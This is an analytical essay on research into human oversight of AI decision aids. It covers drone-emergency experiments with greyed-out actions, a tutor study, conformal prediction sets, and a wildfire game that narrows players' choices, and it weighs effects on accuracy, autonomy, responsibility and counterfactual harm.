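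The figures in the table allow a rough test. If people with six open actions either know the answer or guess blindly among all six, a 33% success rate means that about 20% know the answer and the rest are guessing. With two open actions, the same people should be right about 60% of the time, because half of the guesses would succeed. If people with two open actions do worse, the remaining wrong action must have been more attractive than a random one.

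| | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two open, predicted | 60% | 70% | 77% |
| Two open, actual | 48% | 70% | 62% |
| Four open, predicted | 40% | 55% | 65% |
| Four open, actual | 46% | 57% | 60% |

The group with two open actions fell 12 points short of the prediction in round 1 and 15 points short in round 9, but matched it in round 5. The group with four was close to the prediction throughout. This fits the explanation fairly well, since the most tempting mistake is the only wrong action open to the group with two, but one of three open to the group with four. However, the differences between groups have standard errors of around six points, so the evidence is suggestive at best. A better test would be to count which wrong actions the group with six chose in the researchers' published data. Another would be to add a group with two open actions, the right one and a wrong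 one that hardly anyone finds tempting.

The filter in the two-action group resembles the rule discussed in the previous section, which keeps the right command available along with the most tempting wrong one. The rule was part of the study's design but was not shown on screen, so participants had little chance to use it as a clue.

The choice of tempting wrong actions also limits what the experiment can show about other filters. If a filter greys out tempting mistakes and leaves implausible actions open, two open actions could be much better than six. So the number of open actions is a poor measure of how much a filter helps. A designer also needs to know which mistakes overseers make without the filter and whether the filter prevents them.

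### Autonomy, meaningfulness and workload

The researchers had expected the grey buttons to make the task easier by reducing the number of choices, but thought they might also frustrate the need for autonomy, which in psychology means the need to have choices and initiate one's own actions. Research on work design links autonomy to finding work meaningful, and meaningfulness to long-term motivation and satisfaction.

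People with one open action reported less autonomy than each of the other groups. They also found the task less meaningful than people with two or six open actions did, but the difference from the group with four was not significant. Their workload was only about 0.3 to 0.45 points lower on the seven-point scale than that of people with four or six open actions. Motivation did not differ significantly between the groups.

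These are the average ratings implied by the models:

| Open actions | Autonomy, rounds 1 / 5 / 9 / 10 | Meaningfulness, rounds 1 / 5 / 9 / 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4.31 / 4.10 / 4.17 / 3.85 | 4.96 / 4.86 / 4.72 / 4.53 |
| Two | 4.62 / 5.09 / 4.81 / 4.36 | 5.08 / 5.32 / 5.18 / 5.16 |
| Four | 4.54 / 4.77 / 4.82 / 4.79 | 4.96 / 5.15 / 5.27 / 5.22 |
| Six | 4.76 / 5.05 / 5.05 / 4.79 | 5.27 / 5.36 / 5.43 / 5.38 |

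Faas and colleagues conclude that the effects grew stronger over time. The growth is clearer for meaningfulness than for autonomy. In round 1, people with one open action found the task about as meaningful as people with four did, but the gap was 0.55 points in round 9 and 0.69 in round 10. The autonomy gap opened by round 5 and then mostly stopped growing. Between the groups with one and two open actions, it shrank from about one point to half a point.

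Round 10 is also hard to interpret because everyone had just seen a crash. People with several open actions had usually crashed drones before. For people who had always pressed their one open button, this was the first time following the software had failed, so their lower ratings may partly reflect disappointment with it. The round 9 ratings avoid this problem and still show a gap.

The autonomy result is less impressive than it sounds, because one of the two items asked whether the available actions restricted participants so much that they could hardly make their own decisions. Someone looking at five grey buttons could agree just to describe the screen. It seems more remarkable that people with one open action still rated their autonomy near the middle of the scale. The loss of meaningfulness is harder to explain this way, because those questions did not mention the actions.

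Among participants with at least two open actions, accuracy was about five percentage points higher for each additional point of self-rated autonomy. Success could easily have raised the autonomy ratings, rather than a sense of autonomy improving accuracy, because participants gave their ratings after learning whether they had saved the drone. Someone who had just prevented a crash had good reason to agree with the second autonomy item, "I can make decisions about how to prevent crashes independently".

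Ratings of meaningfulness and motivation were not related to accuracy, but people who gave higher ratings took slightly longer to decide, by about 70 milliseconds per point of meaningfulness and 100 milliseconds per point of motivation. They may have thought more carefully, or the people who cared less may have just wanted to finish.

Some evidence from real workplaces suggests that losing autonomy can change how people behave. Faas and colleagues cite a case study of loan officers whose main job was to enter data into an AI system and pass on its decisions. The officers began to manipulate the data to influence the result, much as hospital staff seem to have entered false values to avoid alerts. The drone experiment could not produce such workarounds because participants used the system for only about ten minutes and had nothing to manipulate.

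### Who felt responsible for the crash

After the tenth emergency, participants rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone". People with one open action felt much less responsible than people with two, four or all six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from one another.

Faas and colleagues connect this to two conditions that philosophers usually set for moral responsibility. A person must have helped cause the outcome and must have understood the situation well enough. These conditions are close to the causal power and epistemic access that effective oversight requires. People without a choice also felt that they had less influence on the crash and knew less about it than people with a choice did.

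Nobody could have prevented this crash, because every action led to one. The people with one open action were right to feel that it was largely beyond their control. People with more open actions felt more responsible, though they had been equally unable to avoid it. They probably assumed that one of the other open actions would have worked, as one had in the previous nine rounds. The ratings are evidence about how a screen affects how responsible people feel, which can differ from how responsible they are.

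An organisation that appoints overseers so that somebody will answer for mistakes could give them a few useless buttons and get them to accept blame for crashes they could not have prevented. Faas and colleagues warn that overseers could become scapegoats and recommend telling them clearly where their responsibility ends. A record of which actions were available, and what each would probably have done, would also help investigators judge whether the overseer could have prevented the crash.

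Participants did not blame the developer more when only one action was open to them. The result for the AI system is less clear. The overall test found a significant difference between the groups, and the one-action and six-action groups differed from each other, but the researchers describe judgements about the system as unchanged in their summary. If overseers do not shift the responsibility they no longer feel to the developer or the system, some of it may be assigned to no one.

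Participants held the AI and its developer equally responsible, so the researchers also think that participants treated the AI as a moral agent. That seems too strong, because people also say that worn brakes were responsible for an accident and mean only that the brakes caused it. The statement about the system did not cover whether the AI deserved blame.

### Pseudo-choices

Since two available actions were enough for people to feel autonomous and responsible, a designer could satisfy overseers with options that have no real effect. Both drone papers raise this danger. Faas and colleagues argue that oversight based on such pseudo-choices is ineffective and should not count as meeting the requirements of the EU AI Act.

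They also write that people felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice. The tenth round is more worrying, because six open actions that all crash the drone are a pseudo-choice, yet people with six open actions still felt responsible. The usual sign of a pseudo-option is that it doesn't work, but participants could learn this only after using it, if at all, so questionnaires that ask overseers whether they feel in control will not reliably detect pseudo-choices. An auditor would have to check in a simulation whether different open actions lead to different results, and whether overseers can tell beforehand which action is better.

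Faas and colleagues also say that if an AI left open only one suitable and one unsuitable action, oversight would become ineffective and it would be unreasonable to hold the human responsible. But people with two open actions had this choice in the first nine rounds, where one action saved the drone and the other crashed it. Their choice had a large effect on the outcome, so it was not a pseudo-choice in the sense of a button that does nothing. However, the software left the right action open every time, so the person could add nothing except a mistake. A choice like this is useful only if the overseer sometimes has information that the software lacks.

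Participants rarely refused all open actions, even allowing for inconsistencies in the reported figures. *Don't blame me* reports 22 refusals with one open action, 11 with two, 6 with four and 11 with six, each out of 700 decisions. These add up to 50, but the discussion gives 44 out of 2,800. The difference equals the 6 refusals from the group with four open actions, so the researchers may have left that group out of the total by mistake. The denominators also seem to include people who had been excluded, since the 274 remaining participants made 2,740 decisions.

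Faas and colleagues suggest that people seldom refused because refusing was itself a pseudo-choice that could not resolve the emergency. That is plausible, though trust in the software could also explain why they seldom refused. People with one open action, who could disagree only by refusing, did so about 3% of the time, more often than any other group.

### Whether one open action is oversight

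Faas and colleagues ask why anyone would employ a human coordinator who has only one button available and must press it to prevent a crash. They answer that the law may require a person even where the software leaves little to decide. In the 2026 paper, they also question whether human oversight should be mandatory when performance improves only once the human has no meaningful choice left.

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, use a distinction between people who are a necessary step in a process, which cannot produce a result without them, and people who stand outside the process and can correct what it would otherwise do. On this view, only the second role counts as oversight, and a person who routinely approves every output does not provide it.

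In the drone experiment, the person with one open action had to click it to keep the drone from crashing and had no way to make a correction. A single open action may still be part of oversight, depending largely on what happens after a refusal. If the drone hovers safely when the coordinator declines "land here", the coordinator has a veto and can use it when a child runs onto the lawn. If the drone crashes instead, the coordinator technically has the ability to disregard the software's output, which Article 14 of the AI Act requires for high-risk systems, but gains nothing by using it.

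A screen with only one available action should therefore show what will happen if the overseer does not press it. The overseer also needs enough time and information to judge the action, and a safe way to refuse it. If there is no safe alternative and no time to check, it would be more honest to let the software act automatically and give the human a different task, such as deciding beforehand when drones may fly.

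### A filter that never hid the right action

The good result when only one action was left open depends on the software being right. In the first nine rounds, the software never greyed out the action that would have saved the drone, and in the tenth no action could have saved it. The experiment therefore did not measure whether people rely too much on a faulty filter or notice when it greys out the right action. It also gave people no way to override the filter.

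The accuracy figures give a rough idea of how good a filter would have to be. If the filter leaves only one action open and people always choose it, they succeed exactly as often as the software picks the right action. Participants with six open actions reached about 61% accuracy by round 9, so even a mediocre filter of this kind could do better. A filter that leaves two actions open would have to be much more reliable. Participants with two open actions reached 62% when the right action was always among them, so the filter would have to include the right action about 98% of the time to match the 61% reached with six. For complete beginners, 69% would be enough, because they did so poorly with six. These thresholds rest on uncertain estimates and assume that people use an imperfect filter in the same way as a perfect one.

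The results also apply only to novices. Faas and colleagues note that most participants presumably had little experience with drones. An expert might be right far more often with six open actions, which would leave less room for a filter to help and make its mistakes more harmful. The researchers suggest that experienced drone pilots could resent losing choices more than professional overseers, who may be used to intervening only at certain points. Nobody has tested this in the drone task.

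The experiment was a simulation in which a crash harmed nobody. Every video ended in an emergency, whereas a real coordinator might wait for hours before anything happens. Participants also had to explain each decision in writing, which probably kept them more attentive than a coordinator on a quiet shift.

Another problem is that the two papers give grey different meanings. In the 2024 paper, the grey actions are those the AI does not recommend, while in *Don't blame me* they are those it has classified as unsafe. As with the grey "land here" button discussed earlier, these meanings call for different responses. People may also feel more restricted when the software disables an action that is merely not recommended, so the effects on autonomy might change with the explanation even if the buttons looked the same. An experiment that varied only the label would be an easy way to test this.

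### Eight tutors over three months

The drone experiment could show only the first minutes of an overseer's work. In the tutor study, Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors of a university statistics course for three months. An AI learning assistant helped 159 students with their exercises, and the tutors read anonymised records of the conversations. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week and say what the assistant should have done differently. They did this alongside teaching and grading.

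The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, ran two workshops and handed out four questionnaires. They looked at five characteristics of good work: whether the work is stimulating, whether people develop mastery, how much autonomy they have, how connected they are to others, and whether the demands are tolerable.

Tutors complained mainly that the task was repetitive, that they didn't know whether their comments had any effect, and that they had little connection with the students. The workload was manageable, and they could decide largely for themselves how to review the conversations. One said the task was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". Another described commenting on the assistant's misbehaviour as "empowering", but the tutors valued such moments mainly when they expected the assistant to improve.

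The lecturer first wanted to assess the quality of the tutors' comments, so the researchers used them only once to change the assistant, in week 9. The tutors had plenty of freedom in how they wrote their comments, but most of the comments changed nothing. They soon doubted whether their work mattered, whereas the drone participants could not have discovered before the tenth crash that their choices were useless. People may therefore be satisfied with a pseudo-choice for ten minutes but become demoralised by it over a semester.

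The comparison also shows that autonomy alone does not make oversight meaningful. In the drone experiment, people with more available actions found the task more meaningful, but they also saw the result of every decision immediately. The tutors had autonomy without that feedback. Giving overseers more actions may do little to make their work meaningful if they never learn what their interventions achieved.

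In week 9, the researchers added five features to the tutors' interface and revised the assistant's instructions to reflect their comments:

| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Filter for choosing conversations | Tutors liked it because they could concentrate on the more interesting ones |
| Page for sharing conversations with other tutors | It created a sense of community |
| Inbox with feedback on tutors' comments | Tutors valued it but wanted feedback more often |
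| Button to save a conversation for later | Tutors said little about it, but one used it to discuss conversations with colleagues |
| Messages to students | Some tutors could intervene more directly, but students could not reply |
| Revised instructions for the assistant | Tutors saw more purpose in the task but wanted continuous changes |

In the questionnaires, ratings of mastery rose for seven of the eight tutors and stayed the same for the other. All but one rated the task the same or lower for connection with others after the changes, although they praised the sharing page in the workshop. The researchers think the new features may have made tutors more aware of what was missing.

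The study had only eight participants, too few for firm statistical conclusions, and they used the new interface for only about three weeks. It had no comparison group, and the tutors' own studies became more demanding towards the end of the semester. It also concerned finished conversations, so nobody had to act within seconds. The results therefore probably apply better to people who review the records of AI agents than to drone coordinators.

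The tutors disagreed about how the assistant should behave, a problem that had little to do with the interface. One tutor even realised that they had criticised something in one conversation and its opposite in another. A screen can make such contradictions visible and help people discuss them, but somebody with the necessary authority still has to decide what good behaviour is. Without that standard, an overseer cannot tell which of the assistant's answers are mistakes.

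## How software chooses which actions to leave open

In the drone experiment, the researchers picked the open actions by hand and knew which one was right. Software that filters commands during a real flight has only its own estimates of which command is right, so it needs a rule for when a command is doubtful enough to grey out. Most such rules come from research on one-off judgements, such as naming the object in a photograph. A newer system applies this kind of rule to tasks in which each action changes the next situation.

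### Building a prediction set

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories and usually gives each category a confidence score between 0 and 1. These scores are unreliable as probabilities, since a neural network that scores an answer 0.9 may be right much less than 90% of the time. A prediction set is a shortlist of the answers that might be right. The simplest kind has a fixed length, such as the top three answers, whatever their scores.

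Conformal prediction is a method that lets the length vary and controls how often the right answer is missing. Suppose a classifier scores a drone's six commands, and the designer wants the right one to be open 90% of the time:

1. The designer collects some calibration cases, which are past situations where the right command is known and which the classifier did not see in training. This example uses 19.
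2. For each case, the designer subtracts the classifier's confidence in the right command from 1. The result is small if the classifier favoured the right command and close to 1 if it nearly ruled it out.
3. The designer sorts the 19 results and takes the 18th smallest as the threshold. In general, with n cases and an accepted error rate α, it is number (n + 1)(1 − α) in the list, rounded up. Here that is 20 × 0.9 = 18. Suppose the 18th result is 0.85.
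4. In a new situation, the software opens every command for which 1 minus the confidence is at most 0.85. A command therefore needs a confidence of at least 0.15.

The same threshold gives sets of different sizes in three invented situations:

| Command | Clear case | Typical case | Difficult case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly back | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Hold position | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Try another spot | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
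| Climb | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Land here | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Lower the package | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Open commands | 1 | 2 | 4 |

If the new situation comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, its result is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The right command passes the threshold exactly when that result is in one of the lowest 18 places, so the probability is 18 in 20, or 90%. Even a poor classifier's sets contain the right command 90% of the time, but they are large and not much use because its threshold lets more commands through.

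### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over many calibrations as well as many flights, but a company may calibrate its software once and then use it for years. By the same mathematics, a single calibration with 19 cases has about an 8% chance of producing a filter that keeps the right command open less than 80% of the time. With 999 cases, that share would nearly always be between 88% and 92%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) raises this objection to medical uses. The usual claim that small calibration sets are enough assumes frequent recalibration on new cases, which the paper considers infeasible in clinics. Relying on that claim could create an unjustified sense of safety.

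A good average can also hide poor performance in some conditions. A filter that keeps the right command open in 95% of cases in clear weather and 60% in fog reaches 90% overall if one case in seven is foggy. The designer could calibrate separately for fog, but the filter would then have to leave more commands open in fog, and longer lists are harder to choose from. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) found that, in two of its three tasks, prediction sets improved human accuracy more for some groups of people than for others, and giving every group the same coverage widened the gap. For a drone, equal coverage in clear weather and fog may still be better, because a coordinator can't select a command that the filter has removed.

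Coverage also doesn't measure how plausible the wrong answers in the set are. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets for images of cervical cells with the sets of labels several experts gave the same images. The prediction sets reliably contained the true class but often included classes the experts thought unlikely. An overseer who knows the subject may lose confidence in a filter that leaves absurd commands open, even if the filter meets its coverage target.

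### Sets people may ignore

Some systems show the set as advice and leave every other answer available. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested this with 450 people in a pre-registered trial, one whose plan is published in advance. Participants identified objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, emotions in online comments or the type of a name in a sentence. They got either no help, the model's top three answers or a conformal set, with a message such as "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of". The researchers made both kinds of set contain the right answer about equally often.

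People were more accurate with conformal sets than with the model's top three answers in all three tasks (p = 0.01, 0.02 and 0.0008). In the emotion task, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with the top three. The conformal sets were shorter on average, and their length also indicated the model's uncertainty. They helped most when they contained a single answer, and had no consistent effect on speed.

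The trial also recorded how often people chose from the conformal sets:

| Task | Right answer in the set | People chose from the set | Model's first answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94.1% | 95% | 83.3% |
| Emotions | 91.8% | 92% | 67.2% |
| Names | 98.2% | 99% | 91.1% |

People chose an answer outside the set about as often as the set omitted the right one, but not necessarily in the same cases. Someone who rejects 8% of sets at random matches the 8% error rate and gains nothing from it. The last column shows that for emotions and names, the model's first answer was right more often than the people it was helping, which weakens the case for combining people and software. People with sets outperformed the model only on objects. Even there, they tended to do worse than unaided people on the kinds of object the model recognised badly, such as bandages and batteries.

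In Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, the choice was much larger. The study had 600 participants, who labelled 16 images each from a thousand categories and could search the whole list. They saw no predictions, the model's first answer, its top ten or a conformal set. Many of the images were unlike those the model knew, because the researchers had added heavy blur, snow or frost. These were the results for the difficult altered images:

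| Help | Images with smaller sets (30 labels on average) | Images with larger sets (91 labels on average) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 52.2% |
| First answer | 16.9% | 40.9% |
| Top ten | 36.3% | 30.1% |
| Conformal set | 45.1% | 51.1% |

The two columns cover different images, so figures are comparable only within a column. Conformal prediction nearly doubled people's accuracy when the sets were smaller. When the sets were larger, people did no better with it than with no help, while showing them the model's first answer or its top ten lowered their accuracy. The software could therefore have withheld its advice for the larger sets without reducing accuracy, and it could identify these cases by checking the size of the set.

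On easy altered images, people did worse with conformal sets (79.5%) than with the top ten (85.7%), although both lists were equally likely to contain the right label. Only the top ten came with confidence scores. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a prediction set does not show which of its members are more credible. Three open buttons likewise look equally good even if the software scores them 0.70, 0.16 and 0.14. A screen could also show the scores, but conformal prediction was meant to replace them because they are unreliable.

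Showing people a model's uncertainty doesn't by itself stop them from relying on the model too much. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw images of blood cells, each with a model's prediction and an uncertainty score. They agreed with the model in 12 of the 30 responses to wrong predictions. The study was tiny and used single predictions instead of sets, but the participants were specialists.

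### Sets people must choose from

Other systems prevent people from choosing any answer outside the set, as greying out does. If the set omits the right answer, the person is certain to get it wrong. But the designer does not have to rely on people to know when to distrust the software, and can adjust the size of the set to get the most correct answers overall.

Suppose a generous filter leaves the right command open 98% of the time, and coordinators then find it 80% of the time, so they are right in 78% of all cases. A tighter filter might leave the right command open only 92% of the time, but if coordinators then find it 90% of the time, the total rises to 83%. If the designer tightens the filter further, so that the right command is open 80% of the time and found in 97% of those cases, the total falls back to 78%. The second filter gives the best result in this example, although it excludes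 the right command 8% of the time, compared with 2% for the first.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested both designs. Participants using the strict version could choose only from the set, while those using the lenient version could also select "Other" and name anything else. The 2,751 participants made 194,407 judgements about 1,200 distorted photographs, each showing one of 16 things, such as a bear or an oven. People alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier alone was right 84.8% of the time.

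The strict version gave better results at every competitive setting. The researchers explain that, in the lenient version, people gave the right answer when it was missing from the set less often than they answered wrongly when the set included it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) cites the same finding as a reason for restricting people to the set.

This comparison doesn't quite establish the cause, because the failures include people who picked a wrong answer from within the set, which they could also have done in the strict version. It would be better to count how often people chose "Other" when the right answer was in the set. The overall difference in accuracy doesn't depend on this explanation, though, and is still evidence against the intuition that letting people answer outside the set can only help.

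People were also more accurate with smaller sets, as long as the sets contained the right answer and the images were not too easy. The drone experiment found little such benefit, probably because the researchers had left the most tempting mistakes open. A classifier instead leaves open the answers it scores as likely, so it may rule out wrong answers that would tempt a person looking at a distorted picture of a dog.

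Software can also restrict people by taking over some decisions. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (2025) describes a system that makes some of the assignments in a matching task itself and leaves the rest to a person. The researchers developed and evaluated it using data from 800 people, who completed 6,400 tasks in which they assigned patients to appointment slots in a fictional hospital. The person using the system isn't shown greyed-out options for patients it has already placed, and has no say in those placements.

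### The wildfire system

When a coordinator tells a drone to climb, the drone faces different wind with less battery, and the coordinator has another decision to make, whereas labelling a photograph doesn't change it. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) built a filter for tasks in which each action affects the next decision, and tested it with a game about fighting a wildfire.

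The game takes place on a grid of 100 tiles, each of which is healthy, burning or burnt. At every step, the player selects one burning tile and puts it out with water, which turns it into a burnt tile that can't spread the fire. The other burning tiles burn out after three steps, but may ignite their healthy neighbours before then. A healthy tile shows between one and nine trees. If it shows three, each burning neighbour has a 30% chance of setting it alight, so with two burning neighbours it has a 51% chance of catching fire. The game ends when nothing is burning, and the score is the number of healthy tiles left.

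An AI agent estimates how well the rest of the game would go after each possible action. The researchers trained it by letting it play 150,000 games without a human. The filter then turns its estimates into an action set:

1. It rescales the estimates so that they run from 0 for the worst action to 1 for the best.
2. It leaves the best action open, along with every action whose score is within a margin of the best. The researchers call this margin epsilon (ε).
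3. It adds a small random amount to the scores of all actions except the best, which occasionally opens one that narrowly missed the cut.

Suppose the five burning tiles score 1.00, 0.95, 0.88, 0.40 and 0. Ignoring the random amount, a margin of 0.10 leaves open the two tiles that score at least 0.90. A margin of 0.15 lowers the threshold to 0.85 and opens three. With a margin of 0 the player can only follow the agent, and with a margin of 1 the player can choose any burning tile. The screen fades the closed tiles, which players can still see but cannot select.

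Like a conformal set, this action set is larger when the software rates several options about equally good. But conformal prediction sets its threshold using cases with known right answers, and the wildfire game has none, because the result of putting out a particular tile also depends on chance and on every later choice. The researchers therefore chose the margin by its effect on whole games, and there is no figure for how often the filter closes the best action.

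### Finding the best margin

The best margin depends on how people play, which the designer doesn't know in advance. The designer has to try different margins with real players and wants to waste as few games as possible on bad ones. Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts and must decide which to play next. Here each margin is a machine, each game is one pull of the lever, and the result of the game is the payout.

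There are infinitely many margins between 0 and 1, so trying them all is impossible. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez had only 120 different thresholds to compare, because they used 120 calibration images, and each answer gave information about many of those thresholds. Someone who finds the right label in a set of five would presumably also find it in a set of three that contains it. This inference requires a known right answer, so the wildfire system instead relies on smoothness, which requires similar margins to lead to similar average results.

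Suppose the average number of tiles saved can change by at most 4 for every 0.1 change in the margin. Players save 65 tiles on average with a margin of 0.25 and 50 with a margin of 0.75. Every margin between 0.5 and 1 is within 0.25 of 0.75, so players can't average more than 60 tiles with any of them. That is less than 65, so the designer can discard the whole upper half after testing one point in it. Without that limit, players might average 90 tiles with a margin of 0.61, and the designer would miss it by discarding the upper half.

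The algorithm repeats this reasoning on ever smaller intervals:

1. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into two halves and tests the midpoint of each in several games.
2. It discards an interval if its midpoint did so much worse than the best one that the interval is unlikely to contain the best margin.
3. It cuts the remaining intervals in half and tests the new midpoints in more games, because it now has to detect smaller differences.
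4. When it runs out of games, it returns the midpoint with the best average.

The random amount in the filter smooths the results. Without it, the tile with a score of 0.88 would be closed at a margin of 0.119 and open at 0.12, and this sudden change could affect the rest of the game. In the study, the random amount was usually below 0.01 and rarely above 0.02. The tile is therefore open about 5% of the time at a margin of 0.10, about 32% of the time at 0.11, and always at 0.12 or above.

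The researchers prove that this makes the average result smooth, but their proof allows very steep changes. With the study's settings, the result could in theory change by about 1.6 million times the largest possible reward of a single step for each unit of margin. The proof shows that some limit exists, but the evidence that a practical one works comes from their test of the algorithm. They assumed a limit of 150, and the algorithm got closer to the best margin than a method that spreads its games evenly over 100 margins.

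That test replayed results from games people had already played with many different margins. One run shown in the paper used 30,000 simulated pulls, nearly twice the number of games in the study. An operator of real drones couldn't risk thousands of trials with bad margins, so this kind of tuning would have to happen in a simulator, where people might behave differently.

### What 1,600 players achieved

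The researchers recruited 1,600 people online, who each played 10 games after a tutorial and a comprehension test. The 16,000 games covered about 40 margins, with 400 games for each, and each player's games used several margins. Most of the margins were between 0 and 0.3, because simulated players, modelled on 30 volunteers, had done best in that range.

Players did best with margins between about 0.08 and 0.12. Their average reward was 29.65% better than that of people who could choose any burning tile and 2.31% better than that of the AI agent playing alone. The researchers report that both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.01).

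A player's reward in this game falls by one point for every tile that catches fire, with slightly less weight on later steps. The percentages therefore seem to mean that players with the filter lost about 30% less than players without it and 2% less than the agent alone. The agent alone then lost about 28% less than unaided players, so nearly all of the improvement came from the agent. Since there are only 100 tiles to lose, the players' own contribution can't have exceeded two tiles per game on average.

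The gain may have been a little smaller than it looks. The researchers picked the best range after seeing the results for about 40 margins, and the best of many noisy averages tends to be partly lucky. Pooling neighbouring margins reduces this problem, and luck alone is a less plausible explanation because several margins beat the agent. A test on new players, with the margin fixed in advance, would settle the question.

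The researchers note that, on average, their method should never do worse than the person or the agent alone. Each is one extreme of the margin, so the best margin must do at least as well as either. This would be true even if the best margin were 0, meaning the human contributed nothing. The important finding is that the best margin was above 0, even with inexperienced players and a much better agent.

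### Why a person can improve a stronger AI

The researchers argue that people often know things that software doesn't. For example, a doctor has talked to the patient, and an officer at a disaster knows which crews are exhausted. The drone coordinator may have heard from the customer that the object on the lawn is a cardboard box. The wildfire game can't demonstrate this advantage because the agent received the same game state the players saw.

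The players must have helped in another way, probably by making different mistakes from the agent. The agent's scores are estimates, so when two tiles score 1.00 and 0.95, their order may well be wrong. A tile that scores 0.40 is much less likely to be the best. The filter therefore lets people decide where the agent's ranking is least reliable, and prevents the mistakes that would probably do the most harm.

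A hypothetical example shows how a person who chooses less well than an agent can still improve on the agent's results. Suppose the best action is the agent's first choice 60% of the time and its second choice 30% of the time, while a person choosing from all the actions finds the best one 45% of the time. If the filter leaves only the agent's top two choices open, and the person picks the best action in 70% of the cases where it is one of them, the person is right 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of the time. To beat the agent alone, the person must be right in more than two-thirds of those cases. Flipping a coin between the two choices would give 45%, and always taking the agent's first choice would give 60%.

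As the software gets better at ranking close options, an overseer needs more skill to improve on its choices, and the margin that gives the best results shrinks. If the only goal is a high average score, the margin will shrink until the overseer has one open button. That would remove the protection a person offers when the software fails in a way nobody tested. The wildfire study doesn't measure this protection, because the agent worked normally in every game.

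### When the right action is closed

A restriction can improve the average result and still hurt people who would have decided well without it. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, define such a case as counterfactual harm: a person who was right alone would have been wrong with the system. Take 100 drone emergencies with the following invented results:

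| | Right command open | Right command greyed out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator right without the filter | 72 | 4 | 76 |
| Coordinator wrong without the filter | 18 | 6 | 24 |

In the four cases at the top of the second column, the filter closes the right command when the coordinator would have chosen it. In the six cases below, it also closes the right command, but the coordinator would have missed it anyway. If the filter helps coordinators find the right command in 13 of the 18 cases they would otherwise have got wrong, they are right 72 + 13 = 85 times instead of 76. Most organisations would consider that a success, even though the filter caused four drones to crash.

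An organisation can estimate this harm before putting the filter into use. It asks people to decide without help, runs the filter in the background and counts how often the filter would have blocked a correct choice. The count measures the harm exactly only if everyone who finds the right command among six would also find it among three. This seems reasonable, but no experiment can verify it, because the same person can't make the same decision twice under identical conditions.

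The researchers therefore also use a weaker assumption that an experiment can check, namely that people are on average at least as accurate with a smaller set that contains the right answer. Some people could then become less accurate, as long as at least as many others improve. At most 18 people in the table could improve, so at most 18 others could become worse. The harm would then lie between 4 and 22 cases in 100, which is a wide range for anyone who has to approve the filter.

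The method finds thresholds that keep the estimated harm below a chosen limit. Data from two studies with human participants showed a trade-off between accuracy and harm, so the setting with the most correct answers can exceed the limit. How to balance the two is partly an ethical question. An operator who cares only about the number of crashes should accept four new ones to prevent 13 others. A doctor who has promised to do no harm might refuse, and a court may distinguish between a mistake the software failed to prevent and one it forced on someone.

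*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) tries to reduce such harm by having the person first propose a set of possible answers, which the AI then refines. The best sets need two thresholds, one for keeping an answer the person proposed and another for adding an answer the person missed. If a drone coordinator had already proposed "land here", the software would remove that option only if it had strong evidence against it. Like any design that asks the person first, this may be too slow for emergencies.

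A visible override is the more obvious remedy, but there is some reason for caution, since people in the photograph experiment did worse when they could answer "Other". That result may not apply to overseers. The participants were less accurate than the classifier and had no information that it lacked. Choosing "Other" also took little effort, and the software did not explain why it had excluded an answer. A coordinator who can see that the software has mistaken a box for a child is in a much better position to override it. An organisation should therefore test whether its overrides correct more errors than they introduce, and should separate cases in which the overseer had additional information from those in which the overseer only disagreed.

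### One margin for every situation

The wildfire system uses the same margin in every state of the game, though Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that a separate margin for each state might work better. Using a single margin may be a more serious problem than it sounds, because the filter apparently rescales the agent's estimates at each step.

Suppose the best tile would save 61 trees and the worst 60. A margin of 0.10, measured as a fraction of that gap, closes every tile that would save over 0.1 fewer trees than the best, although the choice hardly matters. In a more dangerous state, the best tile would save 60 trees and the worst 20, so the same margin leaves open tiles that would save up to four fewer trees than the best. The filter therefore becomes more lenient as mistakes become more harmful, which is the opposite of what an overseer needs.

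Adding a terrible action can also make the filter open a mediocre one. If three actions are worth 60, 56 and 50, they score 1, 0.6 and 0, and a margin of 0.10 leaves only the first open. If a fourth action worth 10 becomes possible, the second action's score rises to 0.92 and the filter opens it, even though it is still worth 56. A margin in real units, such as expected damage, would avoid both problems, but the agent's estimates would have to be accurate in those units.

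The algorithm also sets the same margin for every player, choosing the one that suits the average player best. It might be better to give experts a wider margin than beginners, and to narrow it when they are tired. But if the margin changed with each shift, the coordinator would have to relearn what a greyed-out command implied.

### What the players believed

The researchers recorded the game state, the player's action and the reward at every step, but did not ask players what they thought of the tiles. People may draw conclusions about the open options from the closed ones, but it is unknown how plausible these players found the faded tiles. It is also unknown whether they understood that the agent had ranked the open tiles closely together, or whether they felt responsible when the forest burned.

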